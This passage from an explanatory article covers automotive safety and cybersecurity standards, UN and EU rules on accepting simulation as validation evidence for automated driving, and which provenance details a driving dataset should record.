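Under this division, a sign that has faded in the sun falls under ISO 21448, and a sign that an attacker has altered to mislead a model falls under ISO/SAE 21434. A joke sticker fits neither standard neatly. Someone put it there deliberately but not to attack the car, so a developer could reasonably treat it as part of the ordinary road environment. The car's recording may look much the same in all three cases. If separate teams handle safety and security, they need to share such recordings, because neither can tell from the misread sign alone which team is responsible for it.

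A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, divides the subject by type of error. It focuses mainly on machine learning and describes properties that developers can use to argue that a system is safe. According to ISO, it addresses dangerous behaviour due to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. A draft summary from ISO also mentions the quality and completeness of data. A missed pedestrian is an inadequate output whether the image came from a camera or a renderer, so this division is fairly consistent with the argument that origin does not matter. Origin does matter when a developer has to show that the data are complete, since 10,000 synthetic pedestrians do not establish that the dataset covers the pedestrians a car will meet.

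As of October 2026, all three documents were due to change. ISO lists ISO 21448 for revision. According to ISO's project entry for the second edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the working-draft study began on 3 July 2026. The entry keeps the exclusions for cybersecurity and deliberate abuse. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025) presents plans for a new edition of the cybersecurity standard. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. ISO also plans a series of full international standards on the same subject, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts.

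### Rules on simulated evidence

Regulators also have to decide when to accept simulated tests as evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria and must monitor their vehicles' performance on the road.

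The rules exist in two parallel versions under two international agreements. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), one version, a Global Technical Regulation, entered the UN's registry on 24 June by consensus vote, with the EU, China, Japan, the UK and the USA among those in favour. UNECE also says that an amendment in the same package requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

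The other version, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months to object (UN, 2026), so the regulation cannot enter into force before late January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

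The European Union already has detailed rules of this kind for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A manufacturer that uses simulation to validate a driving system must, among other things:

- document the data used to check the simulation and show that they cover the functions being simulated
- trace each simulated result to the version and settings of the tools that produced it
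- make it possible to repeat a simulation with random elements exactly
- justify how much difference between simulated and real results it accepts
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add suitable safety margins

The approval authority assesses this documentation and may carry out physical tests itself. These rules address whether evidence carries over to the road. They don't ban synthetic data or assume that all simulators are equally good. The manufacturer proposes and justifies the tolerance, so the outcome depends heavily on how critically the authority examines it. The European Union has since amended the regulation, adding requirements for automated valet parking and changing parts of the annex on assessment.

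UN working groups are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

The EU regulation also helps to estimate exposure. Manufacturers must report safety-relevant occurrences every year, per hour of operation or per kilometre driven. The list of occurrences has separate entries for cybersecurity, unauthorised modifications and newly identified scenarios, so authorities can track some origins individually. But the reports mainly count events in which something went wrong or nearly did, so they come closer to measuring r × f than r alone. A falling figure could therefore mean that the car has improved or that it met fewer hazards.

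Annual reporting suits slow trends better than attacks, which can spread in days. Manufacturers must report without delay any collision that injures someone or causes serious damage, whatever its cause. But a manipulated sign that only made cars brake sharply might not appear until the annual report.

### What a dataset should record

Developers need to know how they obtained a sample to weight it, check it or choose a remedy. A label of "natural" or "synthetic" is too coarse, because it would group a staged obstacle with a chance encounter. The following entries would cover most of the uses discussed above.

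| What to record | What developers cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| How the situation arose: by chance, staged, manipulated, edited, generated or unknown | Decide whether past driving can reveal its exposure |
| Date, place and conditions | Detect a change in the rate, or tell whether the rate applies where the car will drive |
| How the sample was selected, and from how many kilometres of driving | Calculate the exposure |
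| The sensor, or the version and settings of the software | Find all samples affected by a fault |
| The original recording or scene | Keep versions of one scene from appearing in both training and test data |
| Who or what produced the labels | Separate a model's errors from differences in labelling |

The selection rule matters even for natural recordings. Waymo's search for rare scenes kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles. If those 6,888 miles contained 12 flooded roads, someone who knew only that distance would calculate one flood per 574 miles. If the search had missed none, the correct figure would be about one per 533,000 miles, so the first rate would be more than 900 times too high.

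Recording which version of a renderer produced each image makes faults easier to repair. If developers discover that one version drew wet roads without reflections, they can remove the 4,000 images it produced and keep the other 96,000. Without the version numbers, they have to inspect every image or discard the whole set. Records of who supplied each sample similarly help developers find and remove the affected samples if someone has poisoned part of the training data.

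The link to the original recording prevents the less obvious error of testing a model on an altered copy of a training image. For example, a developer may turn one photograph of a tyre on a road into rainy, foggy and night versions. If the clear photograph is in the training set and the foggy one is in the test set, the test score will probably be too high because the model has already been trained on the same tyre in the same place. The four images are also not independent tests, since a model that misses the tyre in one may well miss it in all of them.

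The EU's requirement to trace results to their tools covers part of this list, but it applies to simulations that manufacturers use to validate a driving system, not to synthetic images used only for training, which can also introduce faults. A developer with good records can count how many images of each hazard came from each source, and so spot hazards for which the model may have learned traces left by an image generator.

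Some samples, especially images from the internet, will have no reliable information about their origin. Developers should record the origin of these samples as "unknown", because people often misjudge whether an image is synthetic. Developers can still use such an image to look for weaknesses in a model, but they should not use it to estimate how often a car will encounter the situation it shows.
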